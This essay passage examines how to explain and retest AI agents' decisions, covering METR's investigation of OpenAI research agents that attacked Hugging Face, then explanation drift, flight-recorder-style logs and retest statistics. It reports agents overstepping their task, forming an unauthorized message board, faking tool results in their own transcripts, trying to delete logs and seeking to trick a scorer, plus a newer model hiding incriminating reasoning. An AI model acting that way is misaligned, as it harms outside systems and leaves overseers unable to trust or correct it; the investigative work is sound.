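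The investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI told them it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Encrypting a model doesn't destroy it, so OpenAI may be able to restore access later. Until then, nobody could test an explanation of those agents' decisions by rerunning the same model.

OpenAI had a safety reason to lock the model away, and the same reason will often apply to the models whose behaviour most needs explaining. But some reruns would be much less risky than the original test. In the experiment with 24 sampled actions, Min and colleagues recorded only what the agent chose to do next. Investigators could do the same with a dangerous model on an isolated computer with no tools connected.

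### Records made for later investigators

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent of the flight recorder for robots and other autonomous systems. Their "ethical black box" would continuously record data from the system's sensors and relevant information about its internal state. After an accident, an investigator could read what a robot had detected and what it was doing. If the agent had explicit goals and beliefs, and these were recorded, the investigator could even identify the rule behind an action. If the agent ran on a language model, the investigator could still read the record, but could rerun the decision only if somebody had also kept the model's weights.

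Researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto have proposed a record meant partly for language-model agents, the Minimal Explanation Packet. Chaduvula and colleagues describe its three parts and what each would contain for an agent that books flights:

| Part | Contents for the booking agent |
|---|---|
| Explanation | A trace that links the agent's reasoning steps to its actions |
| Evidence and context | The request, observations, tool inputs and results, retrieved evidence, and changes to memory or plans |
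| Verification | Flags for faults such as a badly chosen tool, and checks of whether a replay gives consistent results |

The packet's main advantage over an ordinary explanation is that it includes the evidence. If the agent claims to have checked the fare rules, a reader can look for the tool call in the packet. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues call the packet a "standardized record" and extend it from the system's design to the outcome of its actions.

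The packet alone would not allow a rerun, because the contents listed for the booking agent don't include the weights, the exact model version or the full text the model received. The replay checks also have to be run while the agent still exists, and the packet would preserve only their results. In their own agent experiments, Chaduvula and colleagues used the fault flags, which another model produces by reading the log.

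Stored results could still be very useful. If, in the week of the complaint, the shop had measured the refund rate with and without the sentence about the manager, the packet could contain both rates. A court could rely on them years later, even though it couldn't repeat the test. But the shop would have to know at the time which explanations people would later dispute.

### What the Hugging Face investigators had

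The METR investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had two main records. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and original written reasoning. This is more than most investigators could hope for, but all of it was material to read.

The records were also less complete at first. OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, but they contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. METR asked for a broader set, and estimates that the final one covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The broader set also changed the findings, because it led the investigators to discover that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

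At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained a tool call whose recorded result the agent had faked. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests of the technique, but METR can't rule out subtler ones. Some agents also tried to delete or edit log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI recorded those separately. Any recorder for agents needs the same separation, because an agent that can write to it can change the evidence about its own decisions.

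Technical resets caused another kind of loss. Each one returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its memory and transcript, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it didn't remember sending, so nobody could have learned why it sent them by asking it.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, known as the flag. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, which they had not intended.

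An early explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for them in Hugging Face's datasets. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI also says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks, along with relevant models and datasets.

METR instead thinks the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Part of its argument is that the agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags, and many were confident that their tasks were impossible. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so the flag alone was of little use to them and information about the scorer was valuable. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents' false belief could still explain what they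 did.

METR also had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label the motives each one expressed. They labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. At least 86 agents must have received both labels, so we can't tell from these counts which motive led them to join.

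The AI systems then named the scorer as the primary motive for about 60% of agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR says these motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want a record of another attempt to learn how the scorer had treated it. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful.

Other influences could have mattered. Of the 100, 21 were labeled as involving help for other agents, and 25 as involving a direct assignment from another agent. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned "peers doing it. We should continue." An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations.

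METR's explanation fits the records better than the theory that the agents simply wanted the answers. But the only evidence for it is what the agents wrote and the circumstances in which they wrote it, and the hint and blackmail experiments showed that written reasons can be incomplete or have little effect on behavior. The report describes no experiment in which investigators removed one motive and checked whether agents still joined.

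METR says its reading is uncertain. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts that were often millions of tokens long, and it did not have time to inspect the motive labels in detail. Elsewhere in the investigation, these AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Some of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and METR couldn't rule out that its analysts had deliberately misled it. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, although METR says the report discloses any redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

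The agreed questions were also narrow. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should cover questions including whether agents would have done worse things in different circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Both questions were outside the scope of this investigation.

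Investigators could still test the rival motives if the agent's inputs survive. They would need the text that the agent had just before it joined the attack, and would sample its next action many times without carrying any of the actions out. In one set of runs, they could add the scorer's source code to the text. In another, they could add a credible statement that Hugging Face had no solutions or records for the agent's task. In a third, they could remove the other agents' messages about the attack. If METR is right, the agent should join the attack less often when given the scorer's code than when given the statement about Hugging Face.

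For most of the agents, this would require OpenAI to restore access to the research model. It might be easier for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced 122 of the transcripts in the broader set. METR already had access to that model, including a version without the usual safeguards. But a result for GPT-5.6 Sol would not tell us why the research model's agents joined.

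## How long does an explanation stay true of an agent that keeps changing?

The engineer's reruns supported the explanation that the agent paid the refund because of the sentence about the manager. Suppose the shop then switches to a newer model. The explanation is still true of the original refund, because no update can change why an earlier version acted. But people usually want an explanation to help them predict or prevent the next decision, and this one may not apply to the newer model's decisions.

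For a version $v$ of the agent, let $\Delta_v$ be the effect of the sentence on the refund rate:

$$\Delta_v = P_v(\text{refund} \mid \text{sentence}) - P_v(\text{refund} \mid \text{no sentence})$$

The explanation predicted an effect of at least 30 percentage points, so it is valid for any version in which $\Delta_v$ is at least 30. In the original test, $\Delta_v$ was 77.

The refund rate alone is a poor guide to whether the explanation still holds. Suppose the new version still pays in 90% of runs with the sentence, but now also pays in 70% of runs without it. The sentence's effect has shrunk to 20 points, so the explanation no longer holds, but a manager who tracks only the refund rate for customers who include the sentence would see no change. If the new version instead pays in 60% of runs with the sentence and never without it, its behavior has changed a lot, but the explanation still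 holds.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, proposes measuring drift between consecutive versions as the share of requests on which their outcomes differ:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering or passing the case to a human. To reveal an expired explanation, the set of requests has to include edited copies, such as the customer's message without the sentence, because the new version behaves differently on those. The engineer also has to allow for chance. An agent that pays 90% of the time will choose different outcomes in 18% of pairs of runs even if nothing has changed.

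An agent can drift because its weights, its memory, its instructions and tools, or its surroundings have changed.

### Updated weights

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. In one test, they asked the models whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, with and without an instruction to work step by step.

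| Model and version | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% | 0.1 points |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% | −0.9 points |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% | 15.8 points |

In March, the instruction was a good explanation for many of GPT-4's correct answers. By June, it explained almost none of them, but it had begun to affect GPT-3.5's answers.

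These results may reflect a change in GPT-4's habits rather than a loss of ability. In June it mostly ignored the instruction. Its replies averaged 4 characters, down from 638, and it called about 99% of the numbers composite. Half of them were prime, so a model that always answers "composite" would score about 50% however good it is at arithmetic. But an explanation of a decision predicts what the agent will do, so a new habit is enough to make the prediction false even if the agent's ability hasn't changed.

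OpenAI had labelled those two versions with different dates. Developers can also change a model without announcing it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They sent each model the letter "x", asked for a single token, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Even one more training step can change these probabilities detectably. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per model per year. Of these changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be stable. None affected the 19 models hosted by OpenAI.

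No provider confirmed any of the changes, although one said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish new weights from new server software or a rewritten hidden prompt, and it doesn't show whether any decision would change. It is best used as a cheap way for engineers to decide when to retest. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the models that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through one large gateway return the necessary probabilities.

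Further training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained small models on medical advice and then asked them about other subjects. After a Llama model was trained on only correct advice, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, though he had not planned this comparison.

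He also trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on a mixture in which 75% of the advice was subtly harmful, and tested whether they would turn down resources or powers their task didn't require. Compared with a version trained only on correct advice, their rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower when they answered immediately, but only about 1 point lower when they reasoned first. An engineer who retested an explanation with reasoning on could miss a large change that appears when someone turns reasoning off to save money.

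Kaplan cites one retest, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name had not changed.

### Accumulated memory

An agent's behaviour can change just as much when its weights stay the same. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of a language model play games against one another for up to 500 rounds. In the Trust Game, both players do well if they cooperate, but each can gain by taking advantage of the other. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 50.8% of its moves when it could see the last 2 rounds, and in 6.9% when it could see the last 80.

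To test whether the memory's length or its content was responsible, the researchers kept the memory at 80 rounds but replaced most of the rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. The table gives the cooperation rates.

| Real rounds among the 80 | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-4-Scout-17B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6.9% | 2.2% | 34.8% |
| 40 | 31.6% | 11.6% | 28.5% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 70.8% | 32.7% |
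| 2 | 97.4% | 87.9% | 45.4% |

With 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost every time, so the content of its memory must explain most of the collapse. But both players were copies of the same model with the same edited history, and each player's cooperation also showed up in the recent rounds the other could see, so the rise of about 90 points doesn't isolate the effect of memory on a single move. Mistral-7B changed much less, and in 10 of the 28 model-game combinations, Liu and colleagues classed the model as immune because it kept cooperating as its memory grew.

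A refund agent that stores notes could drift in a similar way. After a few hundred conversations in which customers invented approvals, its notes might make it more suspicious. The sentence about the manager might then stop working, even though nobody had edited the agent.

Stored notes can also affect unrelated decisions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about costs, then set them tasks where those traits should have made no difference. The memories worsened the agents' choice of tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. This happened in all eight models tested.

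Some agents rewrite their own memory and tools. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent might learn a convoluted workaround for a simple task, store it as a skill, and keep using it when a better method exists. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) warns that such an agent can create new risks through routine learning, without an outside attacker. These changes make explanations hard to keep current because no release date marks them, and the version of the agent that was tested may last only until it next writes to its memory.

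Undoing one change may not bring the old behaviour back. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports that an agent's responses remained far from the original ones after its system prompt was restored. The 50 notes it had stored in the meantime are a plausible cause. The evidence is weak, because almost any change to the input altered the wording of the responses. Even so, an engineer who wants to return to a tested version should restore the agent's memory along with its prompt.

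### New instructions and tools

Changing an agent's instructions can greatly change its behavior. In the Trust Game with 80 remembered rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time when it reasoned before moving and 100% of the time when Liu and colleagues told it to output only its move. They chose this example because it showed the largest effect for that model. The largest effect for GPT-OSS-120B was 5 percentage points.

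Someone other than the engineer may change an agent's instructions. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that edited prompts and updated document collections can alter an application's behaviour without any visible change to its code.

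### Changed surroundings

Liu and colleagues also paired players with different memory lengths. Llama-3.3-70B with a memory of 2 rounds cooperated in 52.1% of its moves against a partner with the same memory length, and in 32.2% against a partner that remembered 80 rounds. Its weights, instructions and memory length were the same in both cases, but the less cooperative partner gave it a different history to respond to.

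A change like this doesn't necessarily make an explanation false. If the engineer saved the exact text that the refund agent had before it paid, the same weights will produce the same refund rates from that text, whatever customers have done since. But the explanation may cover fewer new cases. If customers discover that mentioning a manager works, they may start forging letters of approval, and the engineer will need a new test of how the agent treats them.

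The history can also shift behaviour within a single task. *ContextEcho* (2026), based on 57 long programming sessions, reports that even leading models can drift from their usual manner during a session. The benchmark measures response style, not choice of action, but its finding is still a reason to include long conversations in a retest.

### Advice that fails after retraining

The most thorough research on how explanations become outdated covers simpler systems that approve or reject applications. A rejected loan applicant might receive recourse advice such as "raise your income by this much", but following it takes time, and the lender may have retrained its model before the applicant returns.

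In an invented example, a bank approves applicants who earn at least €40,000, and an applicant earns €36,000. The cheapest advice is to earn €4,000 more, which takes her exactly to the threshold. Suppose retraining will move the threshold up or down at random, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of €1,000. She can protect herself by earning more than the minimum:

| Advised raise | Margin above today's threshold | Chance that the advice fails |
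|---|---|---|
| €4,000 | €0 | 50% |
| €5,000 | €1,000 | 16% |
| €6,000 | €2,000 | 2% |

*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proves in general that an update is more likely to invalidate advice that takes less effort to follow, and that under the paper's assumptions the probability never falls to zero. In its experiments, updates could invalidate advice from the leading methods of the time, including methods based on causal models.

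*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) presents ROAR, a method that looks for advice that will still work after the model changes. The paper tests ROAR on lending and education data, with changes that come from data corrections, the passage of time, and a move to another region. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) lists two other kinds of robustness people want from such advice. Similar applicants should get similar advice, and the advice should still work if someone follows it slightly imprecisely.

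Part of this applies to agents. An effect of 77 points can shrink further than one of 35 before it falls below a threshold of 30, so the engineer can retest the weaker explanation first. But robust recourse relies on some limit to how much the model will change, and nobody has a good measure of that change for language models. In Kaplan's experiments, training a small set of added weights on 6,000 harmful answers lowered one rate of acceptable answers by 43 points. Someone who knew only that the original weights had not changed would have had no reason to expect such a drop.

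A shop that tells a customer she will get a refund if she attaches a photo can also do something simpler: honour that promise for a fixed period, even if the new agent would decide otherwise.

### Scores that follow a changing model

Other researchers update explanations as a model learns. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2022) adapts a standard measure of how much a model relies on a feature, such as an applicant's income. The standard method shuffles that feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. iPFI updates the result as each new case arrives, with proven limits on its error. *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) does the same for a measure that divides credit among features much as the Shapley value does.

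A simple running score shows the difficulty. Let $d_t$ be the latest measurement and $\alpha$ the weight it gets:

$$S_t = (1-\alpha)\,S_{t-1} + \alpha\, d_t$$

Suppose the sentence's effect suddenly falls from 77 points to 20. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the score takes 34 measurements to fall below 30. With $\alpha = 0.2$ it takes 8, but random error in the score is about twice as large.

These methods suit models that make many small predictions from a known set of features. An agent's history has no such set, and each measurement of $d_t$ would take dozens of reruns. The scores also describe how much a model relies on a feature across many cases, not what caused one decision. An engineer could still keep a running score for a cause she has already identified, as long as she treats a fall in the score as a reason to run a full test.

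### Explanations that become less informative

An update can also change how much an explanation reveals. Training that rewards reasoning text for how it looks can make the text less informative about what the model does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that the newer model was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. An engineer who moves an agent to a newer model therefore can't assume that its written reasons are as informative as the old model's. Rerunning the agent with an edited prompt avoids this problem because it measures only what the agent does.

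Readings of internal activity need recalibrating too. Kaplan used a published tool to measure a trait labelled "power-seeking" in Qwen's activations. Training on correct medical advice moved the reading about twice as far as then adding harmful advice did, although the model's answers were no less acceptable after the training on correct advice. A shift in the reading after an update can therefore show that something changed inside the model without showing that the labelled trait did.

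### A retest schedule

The timing of retests should depend on the source of drift. The engineer can test a change to the weights or the prompt before it goes live, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends for hosted models. The agent's memory and surroundings change continually, so she has to retest for those at set intervals. *RADE* recommends testing every update on a permanent set of cases and on a fresh set.

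| What changed | When to retest | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Before adopting an update, and after an alarm | The saved refund case on the new model |
| Instructions or tools | Before each change goes live | The saved case with the new instructions or tools |
| Memory | After a set number of conversations | The saved case with the agent's current notes |
| Surroundings | At regular intervals | Recent cases in which customers claim an approval |

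Each retest repeats the original comparison with the same threshold. Suppose that after an update the agent pays in 27 of 30 runs with the sentence and in 21 of 30 without it. The measured effect is 20 points, but its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 40, which includes the threshold of 30. The engineer can be confident that the effect has shrunk from 77 points, but not that it is below 30. If she gets the same rates with 150 runs of each kind, the interval narrows to 11–29 points, which is entirely below the threshold, so she retires the explanation. The sentence may still matter somewhat, but she needs to find out why the new version pays so often without it.

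Some differences between tests come from the servers rather than from the agent or chance. In Kaplan's experiments, an unmodified model's results differed by up to about 3 points between servers. If the old version is still available, the engineer should run it alongside the new one on the same equipment. Running the old version twice also checks the test itself, because the true difference between those two sets of runs is zero. Kaplan did this with 40 versions of his models and found a statistically significant difference in 2 of them, about as many as expected by chance at the 5% level.

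A retest that finds no change also needs an interval. Kaplan recommends stating how large a drift the retest could have missed. "No change detected" means little if a fall of 25 points could have gone undetected.

### False alarms

An engineer who retests often will eventually see a change that isn't real. Suppose each retest asks whether the effect has changed at all, and has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has. Over 50 independent retests, about one a week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

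$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of retests. Each retest then uses a significance level of 0.1%, and the chance of any false alarm over the year is at most 5%, even if the retests are not independent.

The correction makes real changes harder to detect. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the one a test would catch 80% of the time. That is 2.8 standard errors at the 5% level and about 4.1 at the 0.1% level. For the refund, with 30 runs of each kind on each version, the smallest detectable change in the effect rises from about 33 points to about 48. To get back to 33, the engineer would need roughly 2.2 times as many runs.

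She can avoid most of that work by testing in two stages. If the first test raises an alarm at the 5% level, she does a fresh set of runs and judges them at the 2% level. If nothing has changed, both stages will raise an alarm only 0.1% of the time, and she will need the second stage in only about one retest in 20. However, a real change also has to raise an alarm at both stages to be detected.

False alarms are much less of a problem if she asks only whether the effect is still at least 30 points, because an agent with a true effect of 77 will almost never measure below 30. The correction matters most for explanations whose effects are close to the threshold and for monitors that flag any change.

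Chauvin and colleagues needed a much stricter threshold because they made about 375,000 hourly checks, and a 5% significance level would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. They flagged a change only if their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum. This makes the 37 changes they flagged more credible, but they may have missed smaller ones.

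Their method compares one day with the next, so it is also poorly suited to slow drift. They mention an alternative, the CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations over time. If $x_t$ is the effect at retest $t$, one version is

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + (77 - x_t) - k\right)$$

The allowance $k$ keeps ordinary noise from building up in $C_t$. Suppose $k$ is 5 and the effect measures 77, 72, 68, 63 and 59 points in successive months. The effect never falls by more than 5 points in a month, but $C_t$ takes the values 0, 0, 4, 13 and 26, so an alarm set at 25 would sound in the fifth month. The chart therefore suits an agent whose memory slowly changes its behaviour. The engineer should set the alarm level by running the chart on an agent she knows has not changed.

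### Freezing the agent

A company could avoid most retests by freezing the agent, which means keeping the same weights, instructions and tools, and either clearing its memory or holding it constant. If a provider hosts the model, the company also depends on the provider to keep the version unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes in the 19 OpenAI models in their data, which suggests that this is possible, though only for the months they watched.

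Freezing the refund agent would also preserve its faults and keep it from adapting to new kinds of fraud. It pays customers who invent approvals, and the shop should want to stop that. After a successful fix, the sentence should have almost no effect, and the old explanation should fail its retest. *RADE* similarly notes that a difference between versions isn't a failure in itself, since an update may improve the outcomes.

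For decisions that people can contest, such as loans, a reasonable compromise is to let the agent learn only between releases. It can collect new notes and examples while it works, but they affect its decisions only after the next round of tests. Each decision then comes from a fixed version whose explanations someone has checked. In regulated software, a significant change in behaviour may already require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator, so scheduled releases would fit the existing rules better than continual learning.

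The drawback is that the agent will repeat a mistake until the next release. A shop that refunds cheap lamps may do better to let the agent learn continually and retest a few important explanations each month. If a retest fails, the engineer will know only that the explanation stopped being true at some point since the previous test, so she should treat it as unconfirmed for every decision made between the two tests.
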